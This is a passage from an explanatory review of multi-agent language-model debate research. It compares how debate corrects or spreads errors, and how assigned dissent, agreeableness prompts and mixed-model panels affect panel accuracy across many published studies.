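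Training can also help an agent judge when to change its answer. Zhu and colleagues gave the same first answers to copies of Qwen2.5-7B with confidence training and copies without it. Over the following rounds, the copies with confidence training corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones.

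## How often debate corrects an error and how often it spreads one

The change in a panel's accuracy over a debate is the number of errors it corrected minus the number it introduced. Li and colleagues count the two separately in panels of three copies that debate for three rounds. The table gives the full counts for their GLM-4.6 panel on 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
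|---|---|---|---|
| Right at round 0 | 146 (preserved) | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| Wrong at round 0 | 5 (corrections) | 43 (unrepaired) | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debates reversed eleven results, though accuracy fell by only half a point. In debates on GPQA-Diamond, copies of Mistral Small 4 lost 20 of 120 correct majorities and corrected 21 of 78 wrong ones. Four of those 78 questions had no readable first vote, and excluding them changes the net gain of one question to a net loss of one.

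Counting how often copies change their answers doesn't show how often debate corrects errors compared with how often it spreads them. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but the Llama panels lost 8.5 per cent of their correct majorities and the Sonnet panels lost 2.2 per cent. The Sonnet figure is based on only 2 losses out of 93, so the true gap could be much smaller.

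### Collapses in 6,925 debates

The main count covers 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates with six models, in which 253 correct majorities collapsed. The majority first became wrong in round 1 in 149 of these cases, in round 2 in 47 and in round 3 in 57.

Four small open models account for 6,525 of the debates and all but two of the collapses. Their panels began with a correct majority in 3,145 debates and lost it in 251 of these, or 8 per cent. They began with a wrong majority in 3,380 debates and corrected it in 804, or 24 per cent. Debate therefore raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 48.2 to 56.7 per cent.

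A broader comparison covers fourteen models from seven families. The share of correct majorities lost ranged from zero for DeepSeek to an average of 25 per cent for six Qwen models. The Qwen average is misleading because four of the six ran in reasoning mode, apparently with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and most of their replies stopped before giving a final answer. The scoring program then used rules such as taking the last option letter in the text, which the model may only have been considering. These four models lost 22 to 48 per cent of their correct majorities, but 2.4 to 6.5 per cent when Li and colleagues reran them with reasoning switched off. With these new results, the Qwen average falls to about 4 per cent, and the highest family rate is 10.2 per cent, for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

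### Keeping the first vote

Because debate sometimes overturns a correct majority, a developer could ignore the discussion and keep the first vote. Li and colleagues tested this policy, which they call freezing, by replaying the saved debates. With the four small models, freezing every debate would have prevented all 251 collapses but also lost all 804 corrections, making the panels 8.5 points less accurate.

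Suppose a collapse does c times as much harm as a missed correction. Freezing then avoids 251c units of harm and causes 804, so it reduces total harm only if c is greater than 804/251, or about 3.2. If only accuracy matters, c is 1, because both outcomes leave the panel with a wrong answer. But c could be higher if, for example, people check split votes but trust unanimous ones, and so miss unanimous errors.

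The threshold varies greatly between models.

| Model | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Freezing pays if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All four | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

More than half of the corrections came from Qwen3-4B. Without it, the overall threshold falls to 1.7. Some of the Qwen corrections may have little to do with debate. The Qwen3-8B panels' first vote was right on only 28 per cent of questions, yet in a separate test single copies of the model answered about 60 per cent of 188 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If unfinished replies lowered the first vote's accuracy, finishing an answer in the next round would count as a correction.

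The replay also lacks a no-peer control, so it can't show how many corrections required peers. In the test by Hao and colleagues, reconsidering without peers corrected 130 of the panel's first votes and changed 75 correct ones to wrong ones.

Freezing only the riskiest debates did no better. Li and colleagues tuned a rule on three of the models, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each model. The tuned rule never froze a debate, because no version that froze debates improved accuracy on the models used for tuning. A simpler rule restored the first vote whenever the majority changed in round 1. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, but all 74 collapses came from the four Qwen models with unfinished replies. In the rerun without reasoning, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

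### Predicting collapses before a debate

Before running any debates, Li and colleagues also tried to identify models prone to collapse. In their screen, a model answers a question and then receives eight challenges to its answer. These are counterarguments of four strengths, each presented once alone and once with a claim that other agents agree. The score is the share of challenges that make the model change its answer.

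| Family | Models | Answers changed in the screen | Correct majorities lost in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.6% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Microsoft (Phi) | 1 | 46.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen, first run | 6 | 69.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen, with four models rerun | 6 | 35.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta | 1 | 77.4% | 8.5% |

The screen ranks the families in nearly the same order as their collapse rates, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the first Qwen run and 0.93 for the rerun (1 would mean an identical order). But the panels' accuracy at round 0 predicts the order almost as well (0.82 in the first run). After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers had too few families (seven) to show that the screen improves the prediction. Across the fourteen individual models, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.62 with the rerun.

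The screen is little better than chance at predicting which individual debates will collapse. The researchers measured how often a predictor ranks a debate that collapsed above one that kept its correct majority, where chance would give 50 per cent. In the three models with at least five collapses, the screen scored 53 to 58 per cent, while disagreement among the copies at round 0 scored 77 to 92 per cent. The screen mostly measures how readily a model gives way in general, but a collapse depends on the copies' answers to a particular question.

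Disagreement is still a poor reason to stop a debate, because it also comes before many corrections. The full screen takes 16,200 replies for 200 questions, while debating the same questions takes only about 3,000 and measures collapses and corrections directly. A reduced version of the screen takes 1,800 replies.

### Reasoning models and private revision

Models that reason at length before answering might resist their peers' wrong answers, or might not need peers at all. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues tested eleven combinations of reasoning model and test set, using MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each panel revised the same saved first answers both through debate and through a no-peer control, which the researchers call private revision. In the control, each copy received the debate prompt with only its own previous reply.

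The table shows seven of the eleven combinations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Test and model | Collapses | Corrections | Accuracy at round 0 and after debate (%) | Debate's lead over private revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 15 of 716 | 17 of 264 | 71.60, 72.50 | 0.8 |
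| MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 47.20, 47.20 | 4.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 69.20, 73.25 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 74.55, 76.95 | 1.1 |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 8 of 1,260 | 6 of 42 | 95.17, 95.62 | 0.1 |
| MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72 of 1,037 | 22 of 80 | 78.32, 81.42 | 2.2 |
| MATH, gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 7 of 1,155 | 20 of 61 | 87.24, 92.60 | 3.8 |

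All eleven combinations produced both collapses and corrections. Debate ended with more correct answers than private revision in every one, and in seven the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 3 points even though collapses outnumbered corrections by 50, because debate also resolved ties. The follow-up counts ties as undecided and therefore wrong. The panel had no winning answer at round 0 on 207 of the 1,324 problems, and debate led it to the right answer on about 91 of these.

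Much of the benefit of peers in these tests therefore comes from helping a divided panel agree on an answer. Li and colleagues measured this on twelve other combinations of small models and test sets. When ties counted as wrong, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. They then scored ties by the average result of a random draw, so a three-way tie that included the right answer earned one-third credit. With this scoring, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate, and was reliably less accurate in seven of the twelve combinations. Peers still seem to help a little, but a developer could get most of the benefit by breaking ties at random. The comparison for reasoning models also counts ties as wrong, so it probably overstates the value of peers in the same way.

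Longer reasoning may improve accuracy more than debate does for the same amount of compute. Raising gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort lifted the accuracy of its first vote on MMLU-Pro to 74.55 per cent, above the 73.25 per cent that the low-effort panel reached after three rounds of debate. The study didn't match the compute used by the two methods, so it doesn't show which needs less.

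### Why studies disagree about the net effect

The next table compares these results with four studies that were less favourable to debate. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means debate did better.

| Study | Copies, rounds of exchange | Models and tests | Debate minus first vote | Debate minus revision without peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main debates | 3, 3 | Four small models, MMLU-Pro | +8.5 | – |
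| Li and colleagues, follow-up with partial credit for ties | 3, 3 | Small models, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level set SuperGPQA | – | −0.4 to +1.6 |
| Batra and colleagues | 3, 3 | Three small models; knowledge, values and safety | +0.5 to +1.2 | Positive for Llama, unclear for two others |
| Hao and colleagues | 5, 1 | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Choi and colleagues | 5, 2 | Two small models, seven test sets | −3.1 | – |
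| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 10, 2 | Three small models, GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard | – | −1.7 to −27.6 |

Higher starting accuracy alone could turn the net gain into a net loss. A panel that is often wrong at first has many errors to correct and few right answers to lose. In the main debates of Li and colleagues, the first vote was right less than half the time, perhaps partly because of how they chose questions. For Phi-4-mini, at least, they used questions on which the model readily changed its answer. Suppose another panel also corrects 24 per cent of its wrong majorities and loses 8 per cent of its correct ones, but starts at 85 per cent accuracy. It corrects 3.6 per cent of all questions and loses 6.8 per cent, so its accuracy falls by 3.2 points. At these rates, debate helps only if the first vote is right less than about 75 per cent of the time. The rates would also change with the questions,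 since correct majorities are probably less likely to be overturned on easy ones.

Unreadable first answers can also make debate appear to help, as they did in one test by Choi and colleagues. Batra and colleagues measured a gain of about 3 points across all questions, but only about 1 point on questions where every reply was readable. They allowed 2,048 tokens per reply because a limit of 512, which Choi and colleagues' protocol permits, cut off 28 to 50 per cent of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B.

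The size of the baseline vote also matters, because a panel of three copies that debates for three rounds writes twelve replies, while its first vote uses only three. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three agents over three rounds with a vote of nine independent answers, across 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four test sets, but never beat the vote of nine, which led by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. The same-model panels overturned 42.9 per cent of their wrong first majorities, so debate did correct errors, but generating more independent answers worked at least as well.

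Qian notes that other comparisons at equal compute have had mixed results. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a workshop study in which debate scored 1.3 points higher than a vote at equal running time, a difference within the margin of error. The choice of model mattered more in that study, where no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

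These differences explain most of the disagreement over how debate compares with the first vote, but not the losses that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured against a no-peer control. Their copies read up to nine peers' solutions, each cut to 140 tokens and listed with the most confident first, so an agent saw many answers but little of the reasoning behind them. The number of peers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also did worse than its control on MMLU-Hard when each copy saw only two peers. Larger panels may also benefit less from the tie-settling effect, because ten copies rarely split as evenly as three can. Bertalanič and Fortuna also broke any ties by stated confidence.

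The studies also give the copies different instructions. In their main debates, Li and colleagues told each copy to change its answer only if it found "a genuine logical error" in its own reasoning and otherwise to defend its position. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers using a prompt with a critique step. Accuracy fell from 87.81 per cent for a single copy to 87.04 after debate. In 35 to 40 per cent of the cases where the copies first disagreed, wrong peers swayed a copy that had been right. A general appeal to be correct doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) promised agents a payoff for right answers, and the agents abandoned correct answers at least as often as without the promise, and in many cases more often.

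Extra rounds are unlikely to help much. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, most corrections came in the first exchange. In the debates of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini made nine of its ten corrections in round 1, and its only collapse came in round 3. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds before the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require multi-step reasoning.

In the better-controlled comparisons, peers raised small panels' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by between zero and about 1.6 points. The 8.5-point gain over the first vote combines the effect of peers with the effects of answering again and of a low starting accuracy.

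### Errors that spread and errors present from the start

In the 6,525 debates among small models, most panels that finished with a wrong answer were already wrong at round 0, so a wrong final answer doesn't by itself show that debate spread an error. About 2,830 panels finished wrong, and only 251 of them, or 9 per cent, had started with a correct majority. Preventing every such collapse would not correct the other 91 per cent.

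In some of those unrepaired errors, all three copies make the same mistake, so none of them objects. In others, one copy has the right answer but fails to persuade the other two. The two-by-two table doesn't distinguish these cases because it records only the majority answer.

Debate can also entrench an error that existed before it began. In the study by Batra and colleagues, panels of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose first majority was wrong ended unanimous on that same wrong answer 76 per cent of the time. Without communication, the rates were 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama, so more than half of these unanimous errors would probably have occurred anyway. In the rest, communication led the remaining dissenters to adopt the majority's answer.

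Panels tended to adopt the majority's answer to much the same degree whether it was right or wrong. Among Qwen panels that split two to one and then became unanimous, the original majority prevailed in 76 per cent of those that ended on the right answer and 76 per cent of those that ended on a wrong one. For Gemma-4-E4B the figures were 82 and 84 per cent. Llama was the exception, with 64 and 80 per cent, so the minority won over the majority more often in panels that ended right than in those that ended wrong.

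Some procedures leave an error unexamined if every copy shares it. The debates in *SLMJury* stop as soon as the copies agree, so a unanimous answer stands whether it is right or wrong. Continuing the debate gives the copies a chance to find the mistake, though each one then reads only other versions of its own conclusion. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, most of which were solved by mixed panels, a wrong consensus was rarely reversed, but these reversals were more strongly associated with final accuracy than any other change the researchers measured.

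## Assigning agents to disagree

If copies agree too readily, a developer can use assigned dissent, which means prompting some of them to disagree regardless of what they would have answered on their own. An objection could expose a mistake that every copy shares, or help a copy with the right answer hold out against a wrong majority. But the developer doesn't know which answers are right, so these agents will object to correct ones too.

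Researchers have tried five main designs.

| Design | What the prompts ask for |
|---|---|
| Fixed opposing sides | One agent argues only for a claim, and the other argues only against it. |
| Automatic rejection | An agent reads another's answer, along with a statement that it disagrees, and must give its own answer and reasons. |
| Extra dissenter | One more peer gives an answer that differs from the majority's. |
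| Graded agreeableness | Each agent gets a personality somewhere between putting accuracy first and putting harmony first. |
| Starting stances | Half of the agents begin with one verdict and half with the opposite one, but all may change their minds. |

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) assigns agents fixed sides in its essay-scoring prompts. An "Advocate" describes only an essay's strengths and a "Skeptic" only its weaknesses, and neither gives a score. Since most essays have both, neither agent has to defend anything false. By contrast, in an automatic-rejection prompt from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), an agent reads a defence of an answer, followed by the words "You disagree with my answer." If that answer is right, the agent can follow the instruction only by arguing for a wrong one.

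### Opposed debaters and the "degeneration of thought"

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) described an early version of automatic rejection in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to solve what they called the degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reviews its own work, even if the answer is wrong.

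In their example, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. It turns four times, because its centre travels along a circle with four times its radius. Three is a tempting answer because the larger circumference is three times the smaller one, and a model working alone gave that answer, reviewed its reasoning and confirmed it. In a debate, the second agent objected that the first had ignored part of the motion, and answered four.

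Copies of GPT-4o often changed their answers even without peers, but the questions were ones that had already divided the panel. Liang and colleagues chose questions with one very tempting wrong answer.

In one study, each debate has an affirmative agent that speaks first, a negative agent whose prompt says it disagrees, and a judge that picks an answer after at most three rounds. On 200 trick questions in arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 27.5 after reviewing its own work, 29.5 with a vote over several answers and 37.0 with debate. With only 200 questions, chance could explain debate's lead over the vote. Debate also adds a judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling an agent to disagree.

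In a separate test, Liang and colleagues varied how strongly they told debaters to disagree when translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. They found that some encouragement to disagree was necessary for good results. The strongest instruction, that the debaters "must disagree with each other on every point", produced disagreement 98.8 per cent of the time but not the best translations. The researchers suspect that constant opposition turns a debate into a contest to win. Also, if an agent objects every time, the fact that it objects is no evidence that the answer is wrong, so only the content of the objection can help.

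### How strongly the devil should disagree

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested the same design with GPT-3.5, calling the first speaker the "angel" and the second the "devil". On average across their test sets, the final answer was less accurate than the angel's first answer. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the devil, which contradicts the angel even when the angel is right.

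They then added the sentence "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the prompt. An agent can't keep count across separate debates, so the number probably works as a general instruction about how agreeable to be. Higher numbers produced more agreement in the first round. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, raising the number improved accuracy by about 15 per cent. With the number at 90, the design went from the least accurate method on the full MedQA set to the most accurate. The 376 questions are part of MedQA, so the researchers chose the setting partly on questions they later used to test it. The same setting also worked for GPT-4 but did not work well for Mixtral 8x7B.

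A devil that agrees 90 per cent of the time is close to an ordinary second opinion, so the result mainly shows that the original devil did harm and that removing most of its dissent removed the harm.

On trick arithmetic questions the pattern reversed, and more disagreement gave better answers. The accuracy of the first answer helps explain why. A single GPT-3.5 agent got about 60 per cent of MedQA questions right, so an agent that always objects would attack right answers more often than wrong ones. On the original trick questions GPT-3.5 was right only 26 per cent of the time, so most objections would be to wrong answers.

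Suppose that objections correct a quarter of the wrong answers. If the agents start at 60 per cent accuracy, these corrections add 10 percentage points, and the debate lowers accuracy overall if objections also overturn more than one in six right answers. If the agents start at 26 per cent, the corrections add 18.5 points, and the debate lowers accuracy overall only if objections overturn more than 71 per cent of the right answers.

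The arithmetic test used by Smit and colleagues had only 50 questions, each with two suggested answers, so an agent assigned to disagree with a wrong answer had only the right one left. With more options, the agent could easily replace one wrong answer with another.

### One more peer with a wrong answer

A dissenter can affect other agents without making an argument. In one test with scripted peers, Zhu and colleagues had a majority all give the same wrong answer, then added one peer with a different wrong answer. They called this peer a devil's advocate, after a role that the psychologist Irving Janis discussed in 1972. On MMLU, the extra peer clearly reduced conformity in Llama-3 and Gemma-2. It had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with. It also reduced conformity on questions of opinion.

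The extra peer was wrong too, so it can't have helped by revealing the right answer. Suppose a model favours A, five peers choose B and a sixth chooses C. If mistaken peers choose evenly among the wrong options, a peer is as likely to say C when A is right as when B is right. The sixth answer therefore leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. A model might still reasonably take the split as a sign that these peers are unreliable. Or the sixth answer may help by interrupting a run of Bs that the model would otherwise have continued.

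This test can't show whether dissent makes a panel more accurate. The majority was always wrong on the factual questions, so anything that weakened its influence looked helpful.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the devil's advocate and five other methods on 23 open models, including cases where the majority was right. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often a model with a wrong answer switches to the right one when its peers unanimously give it.

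Five of the methods, including the devil's advocate, required an immediate answer. Whenever one of these significantly raised resistance, it also significantly lowered receptivity. For example, a prompt called Reflection raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. The sixth method, which had the model reason step by step before answering, raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where models can work out the answer. It showed the same trade-off as the others on the harder science questions of GPQA and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Hao and colleagues also found that an intervention ignoring which answers were right suppressed both helpful and harmful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

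A dissenter with the right answer is more useful. In tests by Hussain and Nielbo, one correct dissenter in a wrong majority lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA. They attribute this to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity. But the effect is unreliable. When Soffer and colleagues divided agents into groups, a correct ally reduced conformity only if it belonged to the agent's own group and the majority did not, and then only from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. A devil's advocate in a real panel also has no answer key, so it must find the right answer itself.

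### From troublemaker to peacemaker

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied how agreeable each agent was instead of assigning it a side. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from "troublemaker" (level 1) to "peacemaker" (level 8).

| Level | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. |
| 2 | Be polite and try to understand the other agent, but don't compromise on facts. |
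| 3 | Be diplomatic and acknowledge the other view while giving accurate information. |
| 4 | Be supportive and respectful while staying reasonably accurate. |
| 5 | Look for common ground and encourage the other agent's ideas. |
| 6 | Put affirming the other agents first, but try to be accurate. |
| 7 | Make the others feel good, and agree where possible. |
| 8 | Please the other agents, even at the expense of accuracy. |

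Agents at level 1 are allowed to disagree but are not told to, so the scale is a better test of what happens when agents become more agreeable than of assigned dissent.

The main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only the questions on which the agents disagree at round 0 and at least one is right:

disagreement collapse rate = (number of these questions that do not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer) / (number of these questions).

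The collapse rate counts continued disagreement as a collapse. If the right answer is D and three copies answer D, D and A without changing their answers, the majority vote is right but the question still raises the rate. With two agents, every question in the count starts with one right answer and one wrong one, so a pair that settled each dispute by coin toss would have a rate of 50 per cent. Two copies of Qwen3-32B with no assigned personality had rates of 62.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 81.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. They must have stayed divided on many questions or agreed on the wrong answer more often than the right one, but the rate doesn't show which.

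Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates with every combination of levels. For two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, they tested 45 pairings, including some in which one or both copies had no assigned personality. The worst pairing was two peacemakers, at 81.98 per cent accuracy. The best scored 83.87 per cent, 0.25 points above the 83.62 per cent for two copies with no personality. With 45 pairings, chance could easily produce a lead that small.

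Scores for pairs of one Qwen and one Llama 3.3 70B varied more, from 78.95 to 82.06 per cent, compared with 81.00 without personalities. The researchers recommend combining troublemakers with peacemakers, and a panel of one Llama and two Qwens did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But the best Qwen–Llama pair on CommonsenseQA had two troublemakers, so the evidence for mixing personalities is inconsistent. Asking copies of one model to be agreeable did some harm, and asking them to be independent made almost no difference.

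### Dissent when agents know different facts

The agents in these tests all had the same information. In a "hidden profile" task, a method from social psychology, however, each group member knows something the others don't. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling what its members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks.

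In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All of them know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

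The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the road to North Hill, but no single fact would lead an agent to choose it. The agents don't know that their information differs.

Across fifteen models, 30.1 per cent of agents chose the right option after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent of single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use the facts but didn't mention them. When every copy of GPT-4.1 had to state every fact it had in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent.

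Li, Naito and Shirado tested whether dissent would bring out the facts by varying how many of the four agents they told to take an adversarial stance, from none to all four. The table shows the percentage of agents that chose correctly after discussion.

| Model | No dissenters | Two dissenters | Four dissenters | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 49.2 (one dissenter) |
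| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 (four) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 36.1 (two or three) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 88.9 (none) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.7 | 63.9 | 50.0 | 77.8 (three) |

A single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6. The researchers suggest that dissent stopped the GPT-4.1 agents from agreeing too early but disrupted the Gemini agents, which were already pooling their facts well.

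Some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. The evacuation task has three options, so agents that chose at random would be right a third of the time. The shared facts point towards a wrong option, so a group that fails to agree on it will score higher even if it has learned nothing. GPT-5-mini's rise from zero to 36.1 per cent is about what random choice would produce. GPT-4.1 with one dissenter and GPT-4.1-mini with two or more did better than chance, so dissent probably did bring out some facts in those groups.

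The test also used only three tasks. For every model except GPT-4.1, the scores are all multiples of 1/36, which is consistent with each score coming from nine discussions among four agents. Gemini-2.5-Flash's fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but its starting score was unusually high. It averaged 55.0 per cent across all 65 tasks, so dissent might do less harm, or even help, on tasks that are harder for it.

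Telling every agent to share all its information worked about as well as assigning one dissenter, with GPT-4.1 scoring 46.7 per cent on the same three tasks. When the prompts asked the whole group to be conflictual, the agents never reached a majority for the right option.

Li, Naito and Shirado then asked each agent, for two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the 18-task set, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7. GPT-4.1's starting score was unusually low, since it averaged 32.1 per cent on the 58 four-agent tasks in another test. Sharing facts probably accounts for most of the gain, because full disclosure reached 92.6 per cent on the same tasks with no instruction to object.

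The gain may not carry over to copies that debate an exam question. They have the same training and read the same text, so none of them has a fact like the dam that the others lack. An objection can only bring out a different line of reasoning, which any of the copies might have produced on its own. If none of them would think of the right reasoning, a copy told to argue against the leading answer will probably give a weak or invented reason, whether or not that answer is right. The procedure is more promising for copies that have read different documents or used different tools.

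### Giving each verdict a defender

Assigned positions have worked well in one task where the agents do share their information, which is checking whether a summary is faithful. A summary is faithful if its source document supports everything in it. Models that check summaries often miss errors because the text is fluent. But Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that a model could often explain an error correctly once told that the summary was unfaithful.

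They therefore gave four copies of Llama 3 70B opposing starting stances. The debate record opens with two copies saying that the summary is faithful and two saying that it is not. The copies then argue, and each may change its verdict. The debate ends when all four agree or after three rounds. If they still disagree, separate agents settle the verdict.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

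| Method | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Vote over repeated answers | 69.1 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Debate without starting stances | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 |
| Debate with starting stances | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |

Debate without starting stances did about as well as the vote, and adding the stances improved the result by 3.5 to 6.6 points. This comparison is cleaner than most in this area because the two kinds of debate differ only in whether the agents start with stances.

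The method suits this task because there are only two verdicts, so one of the assigned stances is always right and some agent has to look for arguments in its favour. An even split also leaves no majority for the others to join. Models tend to overlook errors, and making half the agents argue that errors exist works against this known bias. On a ten-option exam question, the developer would have to choose which answers to assign, and the right one might not be among them.

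Agents with starting stances found more errors but also raised more false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each. If nearly all of a user's summaries are faithful, the additional false alarms could outnumber the additional errors caught.

### Prompts against convergence in a trading simulation

Agents asked to resist agreement sometimes agree anyway. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents mostly running GPT-5-mini chose share portfolios using historical market data. Each agent had one of six available roles, which included assessing risk, assessing company value and playing devil's advocate. The agents proposed portfolios, criticised one another's and revised their own.

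In debates among four agents, the share of each portfolio held in cash ranged from 10 to 50 per cent at first and from 55 to 61 per cent after five rounds. Even prompts that aggressively discouraged convergence had little effect. Most of the differences between portfolios disappeared at the first revision, before the program that adjusted the agents' tone could respond. These long debates covered only two or three market scenarios.

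A firm limit on revisions worked better in a larger test with 35 scenarios. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the program made them revise again with a prompt that limited changes to 10 per cent. This raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. Gentler reminders had no measurable effect. The improvement nearly disappeared when the researchers added a third agent, and it was one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the limit works in general.

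The limit stops an agent from moving far towards its peers, but it doesn't require the agent to dissent. That can help with portfolios, because combining different ones reduces risk even when none is clearly right. In a debate over an exam question, the same limit would hold back corrections as well as mistakes.

### When assigned dissent helps, does nothing or harms

Assigned dissent is most likely to help when the panel's usual answer is probably wrong, or when an objection can bring out information the panel would otherwise miss. In these cases, the developer has some reason to aim the dissent in a particular direction. In the summary test, for example, the known weakness was overlooking errors, so it made sense to have agents look for them.

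Assigning agents to disagree probably has no effect when the prompt only tells them how to behave and gives them no new information or position to defend. The troublemaker prompts and the reminders in the trading study had this problem.

Assigning an agent to disagree is most likely to do harm when the first answer is usually right and the agent must reject it anyway, as the devil had to on medical questions. First answers are usually right on most exam questions that a current model can answer. Dissent can also disrupt a group that already shares information well, as it seems to have done with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

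Since the same instruction to disagree can have opposite effects on two models, a developer has to test it on the specific model and task. In a suitable control, the agents have the same debate with the same number of replies, but are told to check the answer instead of rejecting it. The developer can then count how many wrong answers the agents correct, and how many right ones they overturn, when told to disagree.

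## Mixing different models

A copy told to object still has the same knowledge and habits as the other copies. A developer can instead build a mixed panel, whose agents run different models, in the hope that one model will detect what another misses.

Mixing models could change which errors agents make at round 0, because models with different training may go wrong on different questions. It could also change how agents respond to one another, because an agent may read another model's reasoning more or less critically than its own. These effects need separate evidence, because models with very different errors might still adopt a peer's wrong answer, and models that judge arguments well might still miss a mistake they all share.

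Mixing models can make the vote at round 0, before any debate, much more accurate. In the earlier example, the same fifth of the questions misled every copy, and a vote of three copies was right 79.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that three different models are just as accurate, but a different fifth of the questions misleads each one, with no overlap. When a question misleads one model, the other two usually outvote it, so the vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time overall. The gain is smaller for real models to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

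### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

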